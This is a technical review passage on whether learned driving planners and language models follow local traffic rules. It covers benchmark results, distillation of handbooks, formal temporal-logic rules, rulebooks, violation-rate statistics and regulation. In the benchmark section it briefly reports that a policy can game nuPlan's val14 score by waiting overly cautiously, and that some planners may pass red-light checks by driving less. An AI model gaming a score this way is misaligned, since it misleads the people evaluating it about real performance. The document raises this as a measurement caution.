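### From a revised plan to a path

Choosing the right option in a quiz doesn't move a car. Li and colleagues tested whether LLaDA's advice improves an actual path. They used GPT-Driver, a planner built on a language model, and trained it on the Singapore part of nuScenes, a dataset from Singapore and Boston. In Boston, GPT-Driver first proposed a path, LLaDA wrote guidelines based on local rules, and GPT-Driver then planned again. The errors below are distances from the path that the human driver took:

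| Planner | 1 second ahead | 2 seconds | 3 seconds | Average | Average collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Driver | 0.27 m | 0.59 m | 1.04 m | 0.63 m | 0.58% |
| GPT-Driver with LLaDA | 0.27 m | 0.58 m | 1.02 m | 0.62 m | 0.56% |

The average error fell by one centimetre. The guidelines may have had almost no effect, or they may have reduced the error by a metre in scenes where a local rule mattered, if those were 1% of the total. Li and colleagues do not report results for those scenes separately. They also do not report a control in which GPT-Driver plans twice without guidelines, so even the small gain may come from having a second attempt.

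The test was open-loop, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that running a language model was too slow for closed-loop driving. LLaDA was also sensitive to mistakes in the scene description, and the image-reading version of GPT-4 sometimes made them.

A safety check of LLaDA's advice found no dangerous instructions in 50 examples each of stop signs, red lights, heavy rain and crossing pedestrians. With only 50 examples of each type, the true failure rate for each could still be as high as about 6%. The rules in these examples are also much the same everywhere, so the check provides little evidence about local differences.

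In a separate survey, 24 people each rated LLaDA's instructions in eight cases. They judged the instructions strictly lawful in 70.3% of the 192 ratings and very or extremely helpful in 82.8%. In at least 24 ratings, therefore, they found an instruction helpful but not strictly lawful. That may be acceptable in advice to a tourist, but instructions to a planner must be lawful as well as helpful.

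### Training the handbook into the model

Ma and colleagues tried to avoid long prompts by using DriveOPD, which trains a model to answer as if it had the handbook. One copy of the model, the teacher, receives the picture, the question and the country's handbook, with every country name replaced by "this country". A second copy, the student, receives only the picture and the question.

The student writes an answer *y*. At each token, the teacher assigns probabilities to what could come next, and training moves the student's probabilities toward them. The loss is

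L_distill = (1/|*y*|) Σ_t D( π_T(· | *x*, *q*, *r_c*, *y*_<t) ‖ π_S(· | *x*, *q*, *y*_<t) ),

where *x* is the picture, *q* the question, *r_c* the handbook for country *c*, |*y*| the number of tokens in the answer, and *y*_<t the part of it before token *t*. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The teacher never changes.

DriveOPD raised InternVL3-8B's direct score from 61.0% to 77.3%, about what the original model scored with the clause in its prompt. The standard deviation across countries fell from 10.9 to 4.9 points. In the error analysis, the share of errors for Japan due to missing or misapplied rules fell from 84% to 34%.

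The training set was the entire benchmark, so the 77.3% is a score on questions the model trained on, which weakens the result considerably. Ma and colleagues argue that this isn't label leakage in the usual sense, because the correct answers never enter the loss. But the teacher can answer most of these questions correctly with the handbook, and the student was trained to match the teacher on the same questions, so it could have learned which answer goes with which picture. Testing the student on new scenes from the same six countries would show whether it had learned the rules, and testing it on a seventh country would show whether it can infer a rule it was never taught.

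Another reason for caution is that a second DriveOPD model, based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 75.7% when answering directly but only 71.6% when it reasoned with the correct clause. A model that had learned the rules should not do worse when given one of them again.

If a picture could come from several countries, the student can at best average the teacher's answers, as with pooled recordings. DriveOPD can store the rules in the model, but the model still has to recognize the country. A developer could remove the ambiguity without a long prompt by adding the jurisdiction to the student's input.

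### Rules that combine and conflict

Drivers often have to follow several rules at once. DriveCombo contains about 70,000 multiple-choice questions set in simulated scenes, under the rules of the United States, China, Britain, Japan or Australia. The prompt names the country. Ma, Zhang and colleagues sorted the questions into five levels. The table gives the scores of GPT-5 pro, the best of the 14 models they tested, from images and from written descriptions of the same scenes:

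| Level | Rules involved | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One rule | 86.9% | 89.2% |
| 2 | Two about fixed features, such as signs | 83.7% | 87.0% |
| 3 | Two about other road users | 72.1% | 77.5% |
| 4 | One about a fixed feature and one about other road users | 69.8% | 75.8% |
| 5 | Two that conflict | 44.2% | 47.4% |

Replacing the images with text raised scores by only two to six points, so misreading the images explains little of the drop between levels. With five rules in the scene, GPT-5 pro's score on conflicts fell to 34.8%. That model dates from 2025, and current models may do better. Thirty human drivers answered 100 questions from each level and scored above 98%.

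Performance also varied by country. These are averages for the six proprietary models:

| Country | One rule | Conflicting rules |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 86.3% | 42.7% |
| China | 85.9% | 42.4% |
| Britain | 83.6% | 41.3% |
| Australia | 79.1% | 37.9% |
| Japan | 73.9% | 37.3% |

Japan was also difficult in GEODRIVE-BENCH, where the Japanese pictures came from a separate dataset. DriveCombo uses one simulator for every country, so different cameras can't explain the gap here. The Japanese questions could still be harder, because each country's questions come from its own rules. Australia's low score suggests that the language of the traffic code doesn't fully explain the gap.

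The scores on conflicting rules depend on a debatable answer key. When one rule requires an action and another forbids it, Ma, Zhang and colleagues use a fixed order of priority to choose the correct answer. Pedestrian safety comes first, followed by emergency vehicles, officers at the scene, traffic lights, signs, road markings, right of way, defensive driving and emergency exceptions. They cite two Chinese traffic laws for this order but describe no separate order for the other four countries, so a model that correctly followed a different order in Japan would be marked wrong.

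They also told the language model that wrote the questions to make correct answers "counterintuitive but reasonable", which probably lowers the scores. One worked example in those instructions marks option B as correct, but its explanation supports option A. The high human scores suggest that such mistakes are rare in the finished test.

DriveCombo also gives some evidence on finding the right clause. When Ma, Zhang and colleagues gave five open models a search that retrieved five passages from the original rule books, average accuracy rose by 2.6 to 4.6 points over step-by-step reasoning alone. Fine-tuning on DriveCombo questions added another 18 to 24 points. The training set included every single rule in the benchmark, so this gain doesn't show that the models could handle an unfamiliar traffic code.

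Fine-tuning on the quiz also improved path planning on nuScenes. Ma, Zhang and colleagues report that one model's average distance error fell 17.3%, from 3.24 to 2.68 metres. But the errors they list at one, two and three seconds average 2.83 metres, which would be an improvement of about 13%. The test was again open-loop and didn't measure whether the paths were lawful.

### Priority to the right as a formula

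An engineer can avoid some of these uncertainties by writing the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections* (2024) gives examples such as "always stay below 50 km/h" and "eventually turn left". The symbol □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually", and U means "until". The ordinary logical symbols are ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", and ⇒ for "if … then".

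Germany's default rule for the ego vehicle *e* and another car *c* can then take this form:

□[ ( near(*e*) ∧ near(*c*) ∧ cross(*c*, *e*) ∧ right(*c*, *e*) ∧ ¬sign ) ⇒ ( (¬in(*e*) U gone(*c*)) ∨ □¬in(*e*) ) ].

The terms with brackets are predicates, statements that are true or false at each moment:

- near(*e*) and near(*c*) mean that each car is close to the junction but not yet in it.
- cross(*c*, *e*) means that their paths cross.
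- right(*c*, *e*) means that *c* comes from the ego vehicle's right.
- sign means that a sign or signal settles who has priority.
- in(*e*) means that the ego vehicle is in the junction.
- gone(*c*) means that *c* has cleared the crossing point.

In words, the ego vehicle stays out of the junction until the car from the right has gone. The part after ∨ covers the case where the other driver never moves. In standard temporal logic, "A until B" is false if B never happens, so without this part the ego vehicle would violate the formula even if it waited forever.

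For Japan, the engineer replaces right(*c*, *e*) with left(*c*, *e*), adds an exception for a road that has priority or is clearly wider, and writes a second formula that makes drivers on the other road give way to traffic from either direction. For Australia, the engineer keeps right(*c*, *e*) at a crossroads. For Britain, the engineer deletes the formula, because nobody has priority at an unmarked junction.

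California's rule needs more than a change of predicate, because the order of arrival also matters. *Specification and Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) has a "right-of" predicate for the position of two entrances and a variable that is zero for both cars when they arrive together. Under one of its rules, if two cars that arrive together face each other and are turning into the same road, the car turning right goes before the car turning left. For left-hand traffic, the rule would have to swap "left" and "right".

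The German formula also allows the deadlock described earlier, in which cars at all four approaches wait for each other. To resolve it, the engineer has to add the provision for giving up priority, which needs a predicate for whether the drivers have reached an understanding.

### Vague terms and exceptions

*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) separates two tasks in writing a traffic rule as a formula: codification, which puts the rule into logical form, and concretization, which defines its predicates in terms a computer can measure. The legal difficulty is often in concretization.

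For example, the definition of near(*c*) has to reflect what German law means by "seriously" hindering a car from the right. With the two-second margin assumed earlier, the ego vehicle needs a lead of about 2.8 seconds to go first, but with a one-second margin it needs only 1.8 seconds. The statute doesn't specify which margin is right, so two engineers could write the same formula and build cars that behave differently when the lead is between those two values.

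Japan's "clearly wider" has the same problem. A six-metre road is a third wider than a 4.5-metre one. If the engineer sets the threshold at 25%, drivers on the wider road have priority, but at 50%, priority goes to whoever comes from the left. The engineer would still have to choose the number, though court decisions could help.

A language model may interpret the same wording differently each time. A formula at least makes the chosen threshold visible, so a lawyer can object to it.

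Esterle and colleagues put exceptions into the premise, the part before ⇒. The main rule for turning right on red in New York City could look like this:

□[ ( red ∧ line(*e*) ∧ ¬( turn(*e*) ∧ stopped(*e*) ∧ permit ∧ clear ∧ ¬arrow ∧ ¬bus(*e*) ) ) ⇒ ¬in(*e*) ].

Here line(*e*) means the vehicle is at the stop line, and turn(*e*) means it is about to turn right. "Permit" means a sign allows the turn, "clear" means the vehicle doesn't have to yield to any pedestrian or other vehicle, "arrow" means the red light is an arrow, and bus(*e*) means the vehicle is a school bus carrying pupils. For Yonkers, the engineer replaces "permit" with ¬forbid, which means no sign prohibits the turn. The rest of the formula stays the same, so this replacement shows exactly how the rule differs between the two cities.

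Li and colleagues object that no one could write all of traffic law in formal logic, because there are too many rules and exceptions, and every new region requires more encoding. This is a serious objection to a complete formal code, but a weaker one if the developer formalizes only the rules that matter for driving and reuses the predicates from one city to the next. Giving the model the rules as text does not remove the exceptions either. The language model still has to find and combine them, and DriveCombo suggests that it often fails when several rules apply.

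The two approaches can also work together. Before the car arrives, a language model could draft formulas from the local code, and engineers and lawyers could correct them. The car would then evaluate the finished formulas while driving, which avoids running a large language model several times a second.

### Ranking rules that conflict

A set of formulas gives no guidance when the car can't satisfy all of them. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) proposed ranking the rules. Their rulebook covers law, ethics and local culture, and each rule measures how badly a possible outcome violates it. They report using the method on nuTonomy's automated cars.

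*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) defines a rulebook as a pair ⟨*R*, ≤⟩, where *R* is a finite set of rules and *r*₁ ≤ *r*₂ means that *r*₂ has at least as high a priority as *r*₁. Two rules can have equal rank, one can outrank the other, or they can be incomparable, which means that the rulebook doesn't rank them against each other.

Suppose a fallen branch blocks the lane of a private hire robotaxi in London at 8 a.m. There is an active bus lane on its left and an oncoming lane on its right:

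| Path | Distance in oncoming lane | Distance in bus lane | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a crew to clear the branch | 0 m | 0 m | 20 minutes |
| Pass through the bus lane | 0 m | 30 m | None |
| Pass through the oncoming lane | 30 m | 0 m | None |

If both lane rules outrank avoiding delay, the car waits. If avoiding delay outranks the bus-lane rule but not the oncoming-lane rule, the car uses the bus lane. If avoiding delay outranks both lane rules and those two are incomparable, the rulebook rules out waiting but doesn't rank the other two paths, so the planner needs another way to choose between them.

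A developer who moves the car to another country can change the rank of one rule and leave the rest alone. DriveCombo's fixed list of priorities is in effect a rulebook that ranks the rules the same way for all five countries. A separate ranking for each country would score conflicts between rules more fairly.

A rulebook can also correct a learned planner without retraining it. The planner proposes, say, 20 paths with a probability for each. Ordinary software measures how far each path violates each local rule and ranks the paths, using the planner's probabilities to break ties. The car takes the top-ranked path. A cloned planner that gives an illegal turn on red a 2% probability would never make that turn if it also proposed a lawful path.

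However, the rulebook can only select from the paths the planner proposes. A planner trained in Germany is unlikely to propose turning right from the left lane, as some Melbourne junctions require drivers to do in a hook turn. At such a junction, even a perfectly written rule could reject every right turn the planner proposed but could not add the lawful one.

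## Measuring whether a model obeys local rules

Measuring obedience takes at least two numbers: how often the car breaks a rule, and how often it fails to make a move that the rule allows. At a hook-turn junction in Melbourne, for example, a planner whose rulebook rejects every proposed right turn would get a perfect score on a test that counted only violations, because the car never turns. If the test counted only arrivals instead, a planner that turns illegally from the right lane could get a perfect score.

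### Violations per opportunity

The most direct measure of obedience is

violation rate = violations / occasions on which the rule applied.

A model's violation rate is the share of opportunities to break a rule in which it does so, and its compliance per opportunity is one minus this rate. For New York City's ban on turning right on red, an opportunity is a red light where the car is at the front of the queue, its route goes right, the way is clear and no sign permits the turn. If a car meets 50 such lights and turns at three of them, its violation rate is 6%, regardless of how far it drove in total.

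The tester has to define an occasion by facts that hold before the car acts. Counting only cars that had stopped at the line would leave out any car that rolled through. The tester should also report the number of occasions with the rate, because a planner that chooses its own route could avoid right turns and so have very few occasions.

Most published measures record something else. Suppose a planner turns right on red at an empty junction in the Bronx, in a scene where the recorded driver waited:

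| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Displacement error | The distance between the planner's path and the waiting driver, averaged with all other scenes |
| Success rate | A success, if the car reaches its goal in time |
| Collision rate | No collision |
| Realism | At most a small loss |
| Violation rate | One violation in one opportunity |

If the recorded driver had turned illegally, a planner that made the same turn would have a displacement error close to zero, while a planner that correctly waited would have a large one.

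Averaging hides the violation even when the recorded driver obeyed the law. Say the planner's error at such a light is 8 metres, and one scene in 200 contains one. The planner breaks the rule every time, so its violation rate is 100%, but this adds only

8 / 200 = 0.04 metres

to its average error. If an update reduced the error by 5 centimetres in the other 199 scenes and also caused the planner to start turning on red, the average would still improve by about a centimetre.

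### What current benchmarks check

Some traffic rules count toward nuPlan's closed-loop score, the realism score from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, and the extended score in NAVSIM v2, a benchmark for planners that work from camera images. None of these three widely used benchmarks reports violations per opportunity.

| | nuPlan, closed loop | NAVSIM v2 | Waymo sim agents, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
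| Direction of travel | Yes | Yes, outside junctions | No |
| Signals | No | Red lights | Red lights, for vehicles |
| Junction priority | No | No | No |
| Reserved lanes | No | No | No |
| Changes with the city | Lane direction and speed limits, through the map | Lane direction, through the map | Only through the recorded drivers |

nuPlan's direction check measures how far the car travels against traffic within one second. According to *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), a study of vision-language driving models, less than 2 metres scores 1, more than 6 metres scores 0, and anything in between scores 0.5. So a car loses points only if it exceeds 7.2 km/h in the oncoming lane, and loses them all only if it exceeds 21.6 km/h. The lane directions come from the map, so the same check works in Boston and Singapore.

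Most planners score close to the maximum for direction. Wu and colleagues list the component scores on val14, a standard set of 14 common types of nuPlan scenario. Replayed human driving scores 99.28 out of 100 for direction, and a simple car-following planner scores 99.24. UrbanDriver scores 96.87, even though its overall score of 53.05 is the lowest in the list.

The check can also penalize lawful driving. On InterPlan, a set of nuPlan scenes with added obstacles such as roadworks and stopped vehicles, the TerraZero policy scored only 88.8 for direction. Some of those scenes probably require the car to enter the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle, which is often legal when the way is clear.

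A mistake about junction priority lowers the nuPlan score only if it leads to a collision, a near miss or lost progress. After a collision, the public software assigns fault mainly from how the vehicles touch, without checking who had priority. A planner in Aachen could therefore pull out in front of a car from the right without penalty if it leaves enough of a gap, even if the other driver has to brake.

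*nuPlan-R* (2025), a version of the benchmark with more realistic reactive traffic, adds two measures: the share of scenarios with a score above zero, and the share in which every core measure exceeds 0.5. A car that drives 4 metres against the traffic in one second scores 0.5 for direction, so the run can still count as a success on the first measure. Neither measure adds a check on signals or priority.

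NAVSIM v2, described in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025), tests a planner in two stages. The planner first receives real camera images and plans the next four seconds. It then plans again from about a dozen artificial viewpoints, generated in advance around the place where the human driver ended up. The viewpoints closest to the end of the planner's own path count most, and the final score is the product of the two stages' scores.

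The score at each stage is a weighted average for progress, safe distances, lane keeping and comfort, multiplied by the results of four checks: at-fault collisions, staying on the road, direction and red lights. Crossing a red light therefore reduces the score to zero. *CodeWAM* (2026) gives the same 2-metre and 6-metre thresholds for direction as nuPlan, but notes that the check does not apply inside junctions. A car that turns onto the wrong side of a street therefore loses points only after leaving the junction.

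The red-light check tests whether the planned path crosses an area that the software has marked as red. The published descriptions mention no exception for a lawful turn on red. However, the benchmark waives the penalty if the human driver in the recording broke the same rule. Cao and colleagues added this filter to avoid penalizing models for labelling errors or for sensible moves, such as briefly using the opposite lane to get past an obstacle.

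For turning on red, the filter makes the result depend on what one driver happened to do. This is what would happen if the signal labels were correct:

| Place | Recorded driver | Planner | Red-light check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh, where the turn is legal | Turned | Turns | Passes |
| Pittsburgh | Waited | Turns | Fails, although the turn is legal |
| Singapore, where the turn is illegal | Waited | Turns | Fails |
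| Singapore | Turned illegally | Turns | Passes, although the turn is illegal |

The scenes come from nuPlan, though, where a red light may be labeled green because the recorded driver turned. Any planner would then pass the test in that scene.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter could hide important failures, since people do not always drive safely. *PlanWAM* (2026) specifies that the filter applies only when the human scored zero on a check. If the human strayed 3 metres into an oncoming lane and scored 0.5, a planner that did the same would still lose half its points.

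Scores from different papers may not be comparable because the organizers corrected the filter after the benchmark's release. *DriveFuture* (2026) marks scores from before the correction with an asterisk.

The leaderboard from March 2026 suggests that the red-light check rarely affects the result. In the first stage, a planner that ignores signals and keeps going at its current speed scored 99.3 out of 100 for red lights, failing in only about three of the 450 scenes. GuideFlow, which had one of the best overall scores, also got 99.3. If only 50 of the scenes required a decision at a red light, three failures would mean a violation rate of 6%.

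Two planners, ZTRS and SimScale, scored 100.0 for red lights in that stage. They also had the lowest progress scores of the 11 planners, at 66.6 and 69.6, so they may have crossed fewer red lights partly because they drove less distance.

Cao and colleagues validated their method by comparing its NAVSIM score with nuPlan's closed-loop score for 83 planners. The NAVSIM score explained about 80% of the variation in the closed-loop score, but they had to leave out the red-light check because nuPlan's closed-loop test does not support it. The comparison therefore does not show whether the check predicts how often a planner would cross red lights in closed loop.

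*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023) defines realism as matching the full distribution of human behavior. A model simulates each scene 32 times, and the realism score measures how likely the recorded outcome is under those simulations. The 2025 version added a measure of whether vehicles run red lights. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) lists its weight as 0.05 out of 1.

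This measure scores a model by how closely its simulated cars match the recorded driver, whether or not that driver obeyed the law. If the driver ran a red light, a model whose cars usually run it scores higher than one whose cars always wait. The measure therefore suits models that predict what drivers will do, but not planners, which decide how a car should drive.

*Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) also reports a separate violation rate for vehicles that pass through a junction on red. This rate seems to include lawful turns.

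TerraZero's simulator, which Wu and colleagues used for training, penalizes travel against the lane and records a red-light violation whenever a car's path crosses the stop line on red. They mention no exception for turning. A map of Yonkers would need another field stating whether drivers may turn on red before the simulator could score a right turn there correctly.

### How many occasions a test needs

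A planner that has never broken a rule in testing may still break it sometimes. If its true violation rate is *p* and the occasions are independent, the probability of no violations in *n* occasions is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

To show that a planner breaks a rule less than once in 1,000 occasions, a tester needs about 3,000 occasions without a violation. If the rule applies once every 10 km, that takes 30,000 km of driving. If the planner breaks the rule once during the test, the tester needs about 4,740 occasions in total, or 47,400 km.

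| Occasions without a violation | Upper bound on the violation rate | Distance, at one occasion per 10 km |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 300 km |
| 300 | About 1% | 3,000 km |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 30,000 km |

A fleet of 15 cars, the size of Wayve and Uber's in London, could cover 30,000 km in ten days if each car drove ten hours a day at an average of 20 km/h. If a rule applies once every 500 km, the same fleet would need 500 days to encounter it 3,000 times.

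Even a large test programme can spend little time in each place. Wayve's tour of 90 cities included 10,000 hours of driving, or about 111 hours per city. A car averaging 20 km/h would cover about 2,200 km in that time, so a rule that applies once every 10 km would come up about 220 times. If the car never broke the rule, Wayve could conclude only that the violation rate in that city was below about 1.4%. Wayve could combine results from cities that share a rule, but combining cities with different rules could hide a planner's failures in one of them.

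The calculation also assumes that the occasions are independent. A tester learns less from 100 passes through the same junction in similar traffic than from passes through 100 different junctions. The planner may have learned that junction from its training data, or it may fail only on an empty road at night. A sensible sample therefore covers many junctions, with and without traffic, at different times of day.

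A tester can create rare situations in simulation much faster than a car would encounter them on the road. But 3,000 simulated red lights provide strong evidence about real driving only if the simulator reproduces the cues the planner relies on.

### Changing only the jurisdiction

A paired test runs the same scene twice under different local rules. For turning on red, the Bronx and Yonkers make a good pair, because they are in the same state, traffic keeps to the same side of the road, and the signals are similar. The tester keeps the junction, the traffic and the route the same, and changes everything that should indicate the jurisdiction, such as the coordinates, the city label and the local handbook.

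Changing only one cue, as in the earlier tests, would give the planner conflicting information about its location, so this would not be a fair test of obedience.

The jurisdiction has to be the only important difference between the two versions. Pairing Boston with London would also change the side of the road, so the tester would have to mirror the scene. The pair should also include a control scene with a "No Turn on Red" sign, where the planner should wait in both places. A planner that turns in Yonkers is relying on the place and ignoring the sign.

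The invented turning rates from the section on turning on red show what a paired test can distinguish:

| Planner | Turns in Yonkers | Turns in the Bronx | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always waits | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Always turns | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Pooled policy, choosing at random | 41% | 41% | 0 points |
| Follows the local rule | 80% | 0% | 80 points |

The Bronx column shows the violation rate, which is the same for the planner that always waits and the one that follows the local rule. The difference between the columns distinguishes the two planners, but it can't replace the violation rate, because a planner that turned in 100% of cases in Yonkers and 20% in the Bronx would also have a difference of 80 points.

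Waiting in Yonkers is legal, so a tester should report it as a delay rather than a violation. Unnecessary waiting matters more at an unsigned crossroads, where a planner that gives way to everyone never violates another driver's right of way but can confuse a driver who is waiting for it to go first.

General scores don't reliably show when a policy drives too cautiously. nuPlan's score includes progress, but Wu and colleagues warn that a policy can still game val14 this way. They recommend also checking realism, since a policy that waits much more than people do will score lower on it.

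Showing that a planner responds to the jurisdiction takes far fewer pairs than showing that it rarely breaks the rule. Suppose the planner turns in Yonkers and waits in the Bronx in all ten pairs. If the place had no effect, each pair in which the two actions differed would be equally likely to go either way, so the chance of this result would be at most 1 in 2¹⁰, or about 0.1%. But ten Bronx trials without a violation show only that the violation rate there is below about 26%.

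Pairing also makes small differences easier to detect, because both runs share whatever makes a scene easy or hard. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) uses pairing to compare two versions of a planner, one trained by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning, on the same val14 scenes. In reactive traffic, the reinforcement learning version scored 0.025 higher on the open-loop measure, with an uncertainty range of 0.013 to 0.036. The closed-loop score also improved, but peaks in jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, became larger. A jurisdiction test would use the same method to compare one planner in two places.

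### What regulators ask for

Regulators in Europe, Britain and California all expect automated cars to obey local traffic law, but none of their main regulations sets a maximum for how often a car may break a law as a share of the times it could.

In the European Union, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets requirements for approving fully automated vehicles. The driving system must comply with the traffic rules of the country where it operates. The approval requirements are shared across the EU, but traffic rules differ between countries, so evidence from signed German roundabouts would not show that a car can handle a French circular junction without roundabout signs. The regulation includes a suggested target for fatalities per hour of operation but no equivalent figure for traffic violations. Member states can still decide where and how automated vehicles may operate on their roads.

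Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving car to be able to travel safely and legally. It defines "legally" as with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. Infractions include offences and breaches that lead to a civil penalty charge, such as driving in a London bus lane during restricted hours. The act also requires the government to publish safety principles, which must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

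The act doesn't give a number for "acceptably low", and the choice of denominator would matter. Suppose a car makes one illegal turn on red every 10,000 km. If it reaches a light where the ban applies every 10 km, it breaks the rule at 0.1% of those lights. If it reaches one only every 1,000 km, it breaks the rule at 10% of them. A limit per kilometre wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

The government planned to fully implement the act in the second half of 2027, so the supervised cars in London were still operating under existing law in late 2026.

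A California law passed in 2024 allows police, from July 2026, to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to a manufacturer when a car commits a traffic violation with its automated system engaged. The law covers violations of local ordinances as well as the state vehicle code. The manufacturer must report the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which controls its permits.

These notices record observed violations but not how often the car could have broken the rule. Ten notices could result from a poor planner, a large fleet or heavy policing. To compare companies or cities, the department would also need to know how often the rule applied and estimate how many violations the police miss.

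No published approval in the European Union, Britain or California seems to have depended on a measured rate of compliance with local rules. Companies may have given regulators such evidence privately, but outsiders can't judge how strong it is without knowing which rules were tested and on how many occasions.
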